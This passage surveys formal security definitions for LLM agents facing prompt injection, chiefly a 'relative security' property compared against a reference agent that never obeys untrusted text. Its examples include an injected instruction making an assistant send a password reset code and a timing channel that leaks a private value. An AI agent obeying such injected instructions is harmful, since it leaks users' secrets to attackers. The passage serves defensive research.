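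*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines four properties: the agent pursues authorised objectives, each action serves those objectives, commands come from authenticated sources, and information flows only where privileges allow. Oracle functions decide whether each property holds, so someone must still supply a reliable way to tell whether an action serves the user's objective.

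Other work starts from noninterference, a classical security property requiring that what an attacker observes does not depend on the user's secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic version for every agent written in its programming language, and the proof is checked by the proof assistant Lean. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a version that permits some leakage, and it estimates violations experimentally.

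Strict noninterference is too strong for many useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests reveals the user's calendar on purpose. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let s and s′ be two possible values of the user's private data, a the text that the attacker supplies, and V what the attacker then observes. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for all s and s′,

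$$\exists a:\ V_{\text{agent}}(a,s)\ne V_{\text{agent}}(a,s')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists a':\ V_{\text{ref}}(a',s)\ne V_{\text{ref}}(a',s')$$

An injected instruction violates this condition if it makes the assistant send a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends one. Making the assistant send the calendar does not violate it, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same information. The task thus defines what the agent may reveal, so there is no need to measure the distance between texts.

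Dongol proved that an agent is relatively secure if, before it first reads untrusted text, its controls permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof lets the attacker choose which text the model obeys and when, instead of analysing the neural network. It requires that each injection make only one call and that the timing not depend on secrets or on the controls' responses. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. In one of Dongol's examples, an attacker who can time messages learns whether a private value equals a reply that the user approved, although the messages themselves reveal nothing extra.

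An agent whose controls block every call satisfies the definition of relative security but, like the constant classifier, may be worthless, so its usefulness needs a separate test. The definition covers only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent delete files without revealing anything does not count. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference.
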